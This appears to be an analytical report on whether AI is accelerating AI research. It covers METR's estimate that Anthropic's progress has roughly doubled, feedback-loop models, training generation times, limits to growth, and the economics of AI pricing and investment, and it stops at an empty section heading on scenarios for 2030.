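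Randomised trials would avoid these problems, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster. By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer tools do speed programmers up. However, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and left some tasks out of the follow-up study. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR (2026) has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more people would accept working without AI.

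### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how much Anthropic's models improved rather than the work that goes into improving them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

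METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

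The estimate depends on which models and dates the analysis includes. Other reasonable choices give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, though that argument is still possible from its public models alone.

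METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI contributed mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

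Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. One member of the METR team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

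Still, Anthropic's private view was close to METR's. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. However, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

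The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

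### From faster progress back to more productive researchers

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute still grows as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not increased, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates an uplift of 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the change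 is due to AI. Faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

The closeness of the tenfold and twelvefold estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems. The tenfold estimate depends on assuming a particular research equation, and the twelvefold estimate is a self-report with all the faults of the earlier fourfold one.

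Tadepalli objects that calculations like Cotra's give AI too much credit, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from research compute. In the equation Tadepalli uses, software progress could triple either because labour rose 7.4-fold while experiments grew as before, or because labour and experimental compute both rose threefold above their old trends. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for extra research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

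Even if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic may have bought the additional chips because AI made experiments more worthwhile. The chips would then be an indirect effect of AI and part of the loop that runs through money. But METR's result would be weaker evidence for a software loop, which has to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the result to reassess each link in the loop. The link from capability to research labour now looks much stronger to Davidson, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in labour. The link from labour to total research effort looks somewhat stronger, because a strict shortage of experimental compute should have prevented such a doubling. That inference assumes that only labour had sped up, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson also slightly raises the estimate of how much research effort yields, because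 new methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but thinks the evidence on whether progress would then keep accelerating "still could go either way".

### A lasting doubling or a continuing acceleration

Suppose new staff and chips alone would improve AI by 1% a month. With a loop gain of 0.5, feedback eventually raises this to 2% a month for as long as staff and chips keep growing. In general, a loop gain below 1 multiplies the pace of improvement by 1 / (1 − loop gain), after which the pace stays constant.

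| Loop gain | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| Above 1 | Keeps rising |

The loop gain of 0.56 from September would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, close to what METR found in November. METR's full range, from 1.3 to 3, is consistent with a loop gain below 0.7. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, other changes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and a loop gain of 0.4 would explain the rest.

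A loop gain above 1 fits the same data. In that case, METR would have measured the pace at two while it was still rising. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration during that time.

The shape of the trend over the next year or two will help distinguish the two cases. To test whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI compares several curves, including a straight line with a single bend and curves that keep getting steeper. If index scores follow a new straight line from late 2025, the loop gain is probably below 1. A curve that keeps steepening is more ambiguous, because the pace also increases from two to three when the loop gain rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still below 1. Scores may also become less informative. METR notes that models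 are close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Measuring the uplift from each new model would be more informative. If r is 1, each index point must add about 8% to research effort for a lasting doubling, and more than 15% for self-sustaining acceleration. A lab could randomly assign similar teams models that are several points apart and compare how much research the teams complete. Cunningham and colleagues call for this kind of trial because existing studies compare working with AI to working without it, which doesn't show how much additional capability helps.

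A slowdown in hiring or chip supply would also test whether the loop gain is above 1. If it is below 1, halving the growth of staff and compute would eventually halve the pace of progress, however much of the research AI does. If it is above 1, progress would keep speeding up despite the slower growth in staff and compute. Both grew quickly throughout the period METR studied, so its data don't provide this test.

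## How long each turn of the loop takes and where it must end

When the loop gain is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up, but the loop gain doesn't measure how long each round of the loop takes. In each round, a lab has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help find the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

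### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter steps

The equation for the software loop treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. This is why its solution can reach infinity at a definite date. Real feedback comes in steps, as when a microphone 30 metres from a speaker picks up its own amplified sound. The sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, which is how long it takes to travel from the speaker to the microphone. Steps that short hardly matter, but a step in AI development can last months.

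Solomonoff's example, in which computers do the research that doubles computing speed, shows the effect of a minimum doubling time. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 4 years. If no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because making the new chips takes that long, the first four still take 3.75 years. After that there are four a year, so speed grows exponentially, 16-fold every year, rather than becoming infinite by the end of year 4.

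| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings by year 4 | By year 5 | By year 10 | Time to become a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinitely many | | | Just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 6 | 18 | 78 | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 5 | 9 | 29 | 7.8 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 4 | 9 | 21 years |

The original version, Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that steady spending on AI gradually enlarged the community of computer scientists. If a year's spending could at first buy AI equal to the whole human community, the equations reached infinity after about four and a half years. If it could buy a tenth as much, they took 11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead expected at least hundredfold growth over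 the 11 years.

Ord proves a general condition for a singularity. The generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and the total improvement must have no limit. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, because they never add up to more than 2 years. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first hundred take 5.2 years, and the total eventually exceeds any number of years.

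The size of each improvement matters little to whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. If each step takes half as long as the one before, growth gets there even when every step adds the same small amount. If every step takes three months, it never does, even when the first step doubles efficiency, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on. Growth in this second case is still faster than exponential, with efficiency reaching 120 times its starting level after one year and more than 360,000 times after two. Ord therefore considers the default outcome of a strong feedback loop to be faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

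A loop's generation time can differ from its doubling time. A loop that quadruples efficiency in each six-month generation has the same doubling time as one that doubles it in each three-month generation. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in which software doubles about every 11 days, could therefore be compatible with three-month training runs if each new model contained about eight doublings' worth of improvements. But improvements that require training would speed up research only once the new model was ready.

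### From seconds to decades

AI systems improve through several loops at once, and some are millions of times as long as others.

| Step | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Revising an AI agent's harness | Seconds |
| Training a 30-million-parameter test model | 12 minutes on one chip |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter test model | 15 hours on 16 chips |
| Training a 4-billion-parameter test model | 2 days on 32 chips |
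| Training Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model | 56 days on up to 1,024 chips |
| Training a leading model in 2025 | 3 months |
| Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology | Decades |

Ord gives the shortest and longest of these durations. The test models come from *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of data for training. It used more than 7,000 models of up to 100 million parameters and 44 larger ones. The larger models took nearly four times as much computing as all the small ones combined. An AI researcher could learn from dozens of the smallest experiments in a day, but would still have to wait days to find out whether an idea worked at the larger sizes.

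*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a complete training run in unusual detail. Pretraining and the stages that extend it took about 47 days, and post-training took another 9. These 56 days exclude the research that produced the training recipe, since the developers used the best one they already had. The three-month estimate for leading models comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which put the gap between successive frontier models at one to two years.

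New versions now appear much more often. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*), and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. But a company can release a new version without repeating pretraining, so release dates are only a rough guide to generation times. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report these times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

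The shortest loops probably run out of improvements quickly. An agent can rewrite its own harness many times an hour, but if the underlying model stays the same, it will soon have little left to gain. Progress then depends on slower loops, such as training a better model.

Loops through hardware are slower still, because new chips, chip factories and the power supply of large data centres typically take years to build. Old chip designs also stay in use for a long time, with a median of 2.7 years for training frontier models, according to Epoch AI.

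Long delays do not prevent fast growth if companies have planned for it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. But the delays make it hard to respond to a sudden burst of better designs, and the scarcest component limits total output. Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Making more processors alone would not have produced many more finished AI chips that year.

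### Shortening the training run

Finding improvements probably takes longer than training in each generation today, but AI researchers could greatly speed up the search. The software loop's minimum generation time would then depend heavily on how short training can become. Eth and Davidson argue that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model.

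Repeating this would give runs of 60 days, 20 days, 7 days, 2 days and so on. The runs would total less than 90 days, so they would meet Ord's condition for a singularity if the research between them sped up as well. But each round needs another 30-fold gain. After four rounds, training would be 810,000 times as efficient, close to the low end of Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can improve, and the next run would still take 18 hours. In this example, software could reach its ceiling long before training times got close to zero.

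Faster progress would also give labs a reason to shorten their runs. A longer run gets more work out of the same chips, but a lab that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In Epoch AI's model of this trade-off, the best length is 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. Algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, so

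g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40

and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier training runs have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around 2027. If algorithms advanced ten times as fast, g would be 11.3 and the best length would fall to about one month.

The one-month figure is only rough. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two assumptions of an earlier version of Epoch AI's model are false, and finds that the lengths of past training runs do not support the model's account of how researchers behave. Still, it seems hard to dispute that a lab has little reason to spend nine months training a model that will be out of date in three.

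Forethought estimates that retraining would make an acceleration last about 20% longer in its central case. Without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. With retraining, the lab must also halve its training time to double the pace of the whole cycle, which takes a sixth doubling. Each doubling of software then takes 89% as long as the last, instead of 87%. The effect is larger when the feedback is stronger. If the pace of research doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would make the acceleration last about 70% longer.

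This estimate assumes that labs shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over the research. Forethought also simulates a lab that automates its research suddenly, while training is still slow. The lab uses half of its computing power for research and half to keep retraining its AI. The table shows how many months the equations take to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
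|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an acceleration will probably take at least ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less. It could also be faster if labs make large gains without retraining, for example through better prompts and tools or more efficient ways to run the same model.

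Neither calculation sets a minimum length for training, although one probably exists. A model learns in steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. One run in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) took about nine and a half hours to complete 30,000 steps on eight chips, or just over a second per step. Extra chips can make each step faster, but the steps must still run in order. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if labs can't divide the work among enough chips. Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers might find ways to modify existing models directly, or replace today's training methods altogether.

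Ord expects every kind of generation time to reach some minimum, which seems right. But how much a minimum matters in practice depends on its length. If training could never take less than a week, there would be no singularity, yet a lab could still train 52 generations of AI in a year.

### When only some parts improve

Progress can also stall while generation times are still falling, because AI may improve only some parts of the work. This causes the temporary "growth spurts" described earlier. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, overall efficiency (A) depends on the efficiency of each process:

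1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process starts out using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process twice as efficient raises overall efficiency by a third. Making it ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82%, and a hundred times as efficient by 98%, just short of the limit of 100%.

The feedback weakens as this happens. At first, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the process is ten times as efficient, the same improvement adds only 0.09%. If the returns to research on the second process are 3, the loop gain starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when the process has doubled in efficiency, and reaches 0.27 when it is ten times as efficient. A measurement taken at the start would correctly show self-sustaining acceleration, but that acceleration would last only a short time.

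A large speedup in one stage of training a language model can save little computing overall if that stage is a small share of the total. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training of the EngGPT2 model used well below 10% of the chips' maximum speed, so there was room for more than a tenfold speedup. But post-training took only 4,000 of about 250,000 chip-hours, so even eliminating it would have reduced the total by just 1.6%. Pretraining took 94% of the chip-hours, so a moderate speedup there would have saved far more.

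A spurt can resume if AI learns to improve the part that is holding back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. AI-driven progress might therefore come in several spurts, each starting when a new generation of AI can do another part of the work.

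### How far away the ceilings are

Ord lists several limits that could stop a software loop before it reaches the best possible intelligence. Neural networks may be much less efficient than the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that people have never put into words. The first AI systems in the loop may have weaknesses that they pass on to their successors or cannot overcome. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence.

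Software was still well short of its limit in 2026. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model with downloadable weights, with about a fiftieth of the training computation. Across three kinds of test text and four rival models, Magic's advantage ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold. The most efficient private labs may already have made some of the same improvements, so the result is stronger evidence of room for improvement in openly available methods than at the frontier.

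Davidson and Houlden guess that software can still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 13 to 34 years of progress at the recent rate of about threefold a year.

For hardware, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, called Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 chip running at full speed uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or roughly 240 million times as much. But an ordinary circuit erases many bits in each operation. If it erases a thousand, energy efficiency could improve about 240,000-fold before reaching the limit. That would take about 41 years if efficiency improved 1.35-fold a year, as fast as computing per dollar. Silicon chips will probably stop well short of the limit because they also use energy to move data along wires. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in principle go beyond it, but today's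 AI chips do not work that way.

The supply of energy limits how much computing and production the economy can do. Trammell and Korinek's comparison implies that if energy use grew by 30% a year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a little over 30 years. Growth could continue with energy from elsewhere in the solar system, but it could not stay at that rate for centuries. Ord notes that expansion to other stars would be slow, and that resources would grow at most in proportion to the cube of time.

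Some measures of AI could reach infinity without breaking any of these limits. Suppose a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, then never. The average number of tasks between failures has become infinite, but the success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, not infinite intelligence.

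Together, the limits suggest that growth would have several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens each generation, continues exponentially once generations can get no shorter, and levels off near the ceiling. The middle phases could be brief and still contain a great deal of progress. Suppose a generation takes three months and software can improve a millionfold, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. At the recent pace, that improvement would take about 13 years. If each generation doubled efficiency, software would reach the ceiling in five years, which requires research about two and a half times as fast as the recent pace. If each generation brought a 30-fold gain, software would reach it in about one year, which requires research about 12 times as fast.

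## Whether AI's gains pay for more AI

In the financial loop, more efficient software lowers the price of AI work, customers buy more of it, and their payments, or investors' expectations of future payments, fund more compute. OpenAI completed the first step in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, rewrote low-level programs that run on the company's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) then announced price cuts of 80% for Luna, its cheapest model, and 20% for the mid-sized Terra, while Sol's price stayed the same. OpenAI attributes the cuts to years of improvements, so Sol's own work probably explains only a small part of them.

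### What a price cut does to spending

Spending is price times quantity, so if the price halves, total spending rises only if customers buy more than twice as much. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage increase in the quantity they buy when the price falls by 1%. The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in price at several elasticities.

| Price elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
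|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No change |
| 1.11 | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The same threshold applies to the use of chips. If software becomes ten times as efficient, each task needs a tenth of the compute, so total compute use rises only if customers buy more than ten times as many tasks. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

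The value of 1.11 in the table comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), in which Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They compared sellers of the same open-source model, and their margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Buyers can easily switch between such sellers, so the market as a whole must respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues therefore think that cheaper AI is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. It might over several years, because businesses need time to find new uses for AI.

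OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 were a larger test of whether lower prices raise total spending. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that customers bought 5.6 times as many tokens from Terra at 60% off and 13.8 times as many from Luna at 90% off. Multiplying price by quantity implies that spending rose to roughly 2.2 times its earlier level on Terra and 1.4 times on Luna. But both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use might have grown anyway. About three-quarters of their gain in market share also came from other companies' models, and spending that moves from one AI company to another doesn't give the industry more money for chips.

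Data on business spending are mixed. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a commentary from the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. In July 2026, AI spending per employee rose by 49% among the top 1% of firms and by 9% at the median firm, although token prices had fallen by 40% since the end of June. Flight tentatively concludes that demand is elastic. A month later, Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the top 1% had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. That still left it about a third higher than in June. These firms supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. But the GPT-5.6 models came out on 9 July, so better AI may have contributed as much to the July increase as lower prices did.

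Over a longer period, spending has grown far faster than prices have fallen. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the price of a given quality of AI on the OpenRouter marketplace falls by about 70% a year. Revenue on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. If falling prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity of demand would be about 3. The true elasticity is surely smaller, because AI also became able to do new work during these years and OpenRouter grew faster than the largest AI companies.

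What customers pay also suggests that they value new abilities more than low prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they moved to better models. If customers do value new abilities more, a lab earns more from an efficiency gain by building a more capable model than by selling the old one for less.

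Supply complicates all these comparisons. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers who ran into usage limits and outages. Such a shortage should raise prices, but token prices fell over the summer, partly because customers moved to smaller models, which need less compute per token. Roytburg reports that the leading models' share of usage dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

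### Who keeps the gain

Even if total spending doesn't rise, a lab can fund more research by keeping what it saves. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion and spends $6 billion on serving customers, and better software then cuts the cost of serving each request by 20%. If the lab leaves its prices alone, it saves $1.2 billion, and the money left over rises 30%, from $4 billion to $5.2 billion. If competition forces it to cut prices by 20% and the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, revenue rises to about $10.25 billion and serving costs to $6.15 billion, so the money left over rises by only 2.5%.

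Competition was strong in 2026. According to Roytburg, the average price that businesses paid OpenAI fell by 38% between the start of August and early September, to 48 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic's fell by 22%, to 90 cents. Customers got most of the benefit. Some are companies that will use the savings to grow, but that money returns to AI labs slowly, if at all.

Models also lose their value quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading model's share of marketplace revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96% in its first year. Rivals' newer models take about four-fifths of what it loses. Most of what labs spend on new models therefore replaces value their old ones have lost, and only $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion of every $10 billion adds to the total value of the models on sale. The know-how behind a model lasts longer, losing about 40% to 50% of its value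 a year. These rates apply to developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, but big companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

### Earnings and investors' money

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue therefore covered about 97% of operating costs, including research. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

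Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the same quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than half of its revenue. That spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to the same Fortune article. At its third-quarter rate, the company would need 13 years to take in that much revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third, it would need only two years. Neither calculation is a forecast, since growth had been 144% the quarter before, but the difference between them shows how heavily the commitments depend on continued growth.

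Cunningham and colleagues note that AI labs in general fund most of their spending with money from investors who expect future returns, and much less with current revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), which used Anthropic as a test case, found that the largest labs were planning infrastructure that cost far more than their profits, but judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

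The large technology companies that build most of the data centres have much bigger earnings, but some of them too have started to spend more than they bring in. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total, up to $740 billion, is about 1.8 times what the four spent in 2025. Flight reports that cloud revenue at the largest providers grew by about 43% in the year to the second quarter, roughly half as fast as this planned spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) adds that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Their operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for their investment,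 so they have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings.

Investors became more cautious in the autumn. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reports that the main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A company whose shares fall by a quarter must sell a third more shares to raise the same amount.

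When a lab relies on investors to fund most of its compute, its compute budget can shrink even as its business improves. For example, a lab might have $3 billion left from sales after its other costs, raise $12 billion from investors and spend all $15 billion on compute. If its surplus from sales grows by 20% the next year but investors provide 20% less, the compute budget falls to $13.2 billion. In a year when investors are optimistic and provide much more, the budget grows much faster than sales.

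The rapid growth of compute since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the money loop sustains itself. Investors can pay for several years of growth before anyone knows whether AI will earn the money back. If they turn out to be right, their money will have made the loop run faster than earnings alone would have. If they lose confidence, compute grows only as fast as earnings allow.

Debt is another risk. Roytburg cites a Morgan Stanley warning about up to $300 billion in bonds that finance smaller data-centre companies, some of which borrowed before they had tenants. If token prices stay low, those companies may struggle to repay.

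### When AI investment outgrows the economy

AI spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, whether it is funded by earnings or by investors. Roytburg puts AI investment at roughly 2% of GDP a year. The table shows how that share would change if the economy grew by 5% a year in dollars.

| Yearly growth of AI investment | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
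| 1.5 times | 2% | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 1.8 times, the four companies' pace in 2026 | 2% | 6% | 17% | 51% |
| 3 times | 2% | 16% | More than 100% | |

Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as the point where "we run out of GDP". Spending would slow long before then, since people also need food, housing and other goods and services.

Compute would keep growing after AI's share of the economy stopped rising, though much more slowly. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, new compute grows about 4.5-fold in a year when AI spending triples, but only about 1.5-fold when spending grows as fast as an ordinary economy.

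Faster economic growth would relax the limit, but perhaps not by much. If the economy grew by 15% a year and spent a constant share of output on compute, purchases of compute could grow about 1.7-fold a year. For compute to keep growing at its present pace, the economy would have to grow several-fold each year. The theory of reinvested output described earlier allows such growth eventually, but only if AI does a large part of the economy's work.

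### Narrow and broad capabilities

The software loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, but economic output depends on broad ones. Software efficiency accelerates only if the combined strength of the software loops exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well, which adds to this combined strength a term for how the link from efficiency to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. The term is negative if the link weakens.

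Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the link by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, which is below 1. Each time efficiency doubles, the lab would see efficiency grow 15% faster, while its customers would see broad capabilities grow 7% more slowly.

The link could weaken because good data and quick ways to check results are scarcer in much practical work than in programming. The division would be less clean in practice than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to also cover much of mathematics and programming, which are valuable in themselves.

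Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. An AI system that only tries to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job. Such an algorithm would be useful almost everywhere. Whether narrow research leads to such discoveries is probably the largest unknown in the link between AI labs and the economy.

A purely narrow acceleration would mainly make existing AI cheaper. Whether that increased revenue would depend on the price elasticity of demand, which seems to be close to 1 or lower in the short run. Broad progress can bring in far more revenue because it gives customers something new to buy.

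### Gains in measured output

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). Part of that growth came from building data centres, which GDP includes as the money is spent, whether or not the finished data centres prove useful. Productivity is therefore a better measure of what the loop produces than a construction boom, which shows only how much money is going in.

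In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small compared with the money involved because most of the spending goes on imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, $70 billion of it on foreign equipment, only $30 billion counts as American output. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the extra spending that comes with higher share prices. That extra spending could shrink if share prices keep falling.

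Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". US nonfarm business output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026), at the low end of the range for the past two years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

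GDP misses some of AI's benefits, such as the help people get when they use a free chatbot to plan a trip or understand a medical letter. Cunningham and colleagues mention research that estimates users would need much more money to give up AI chatbots than AI companies earn from them. But the benefits that nobody pays for don't give AI companies money to buy chips.

### Three scenarios for 2030

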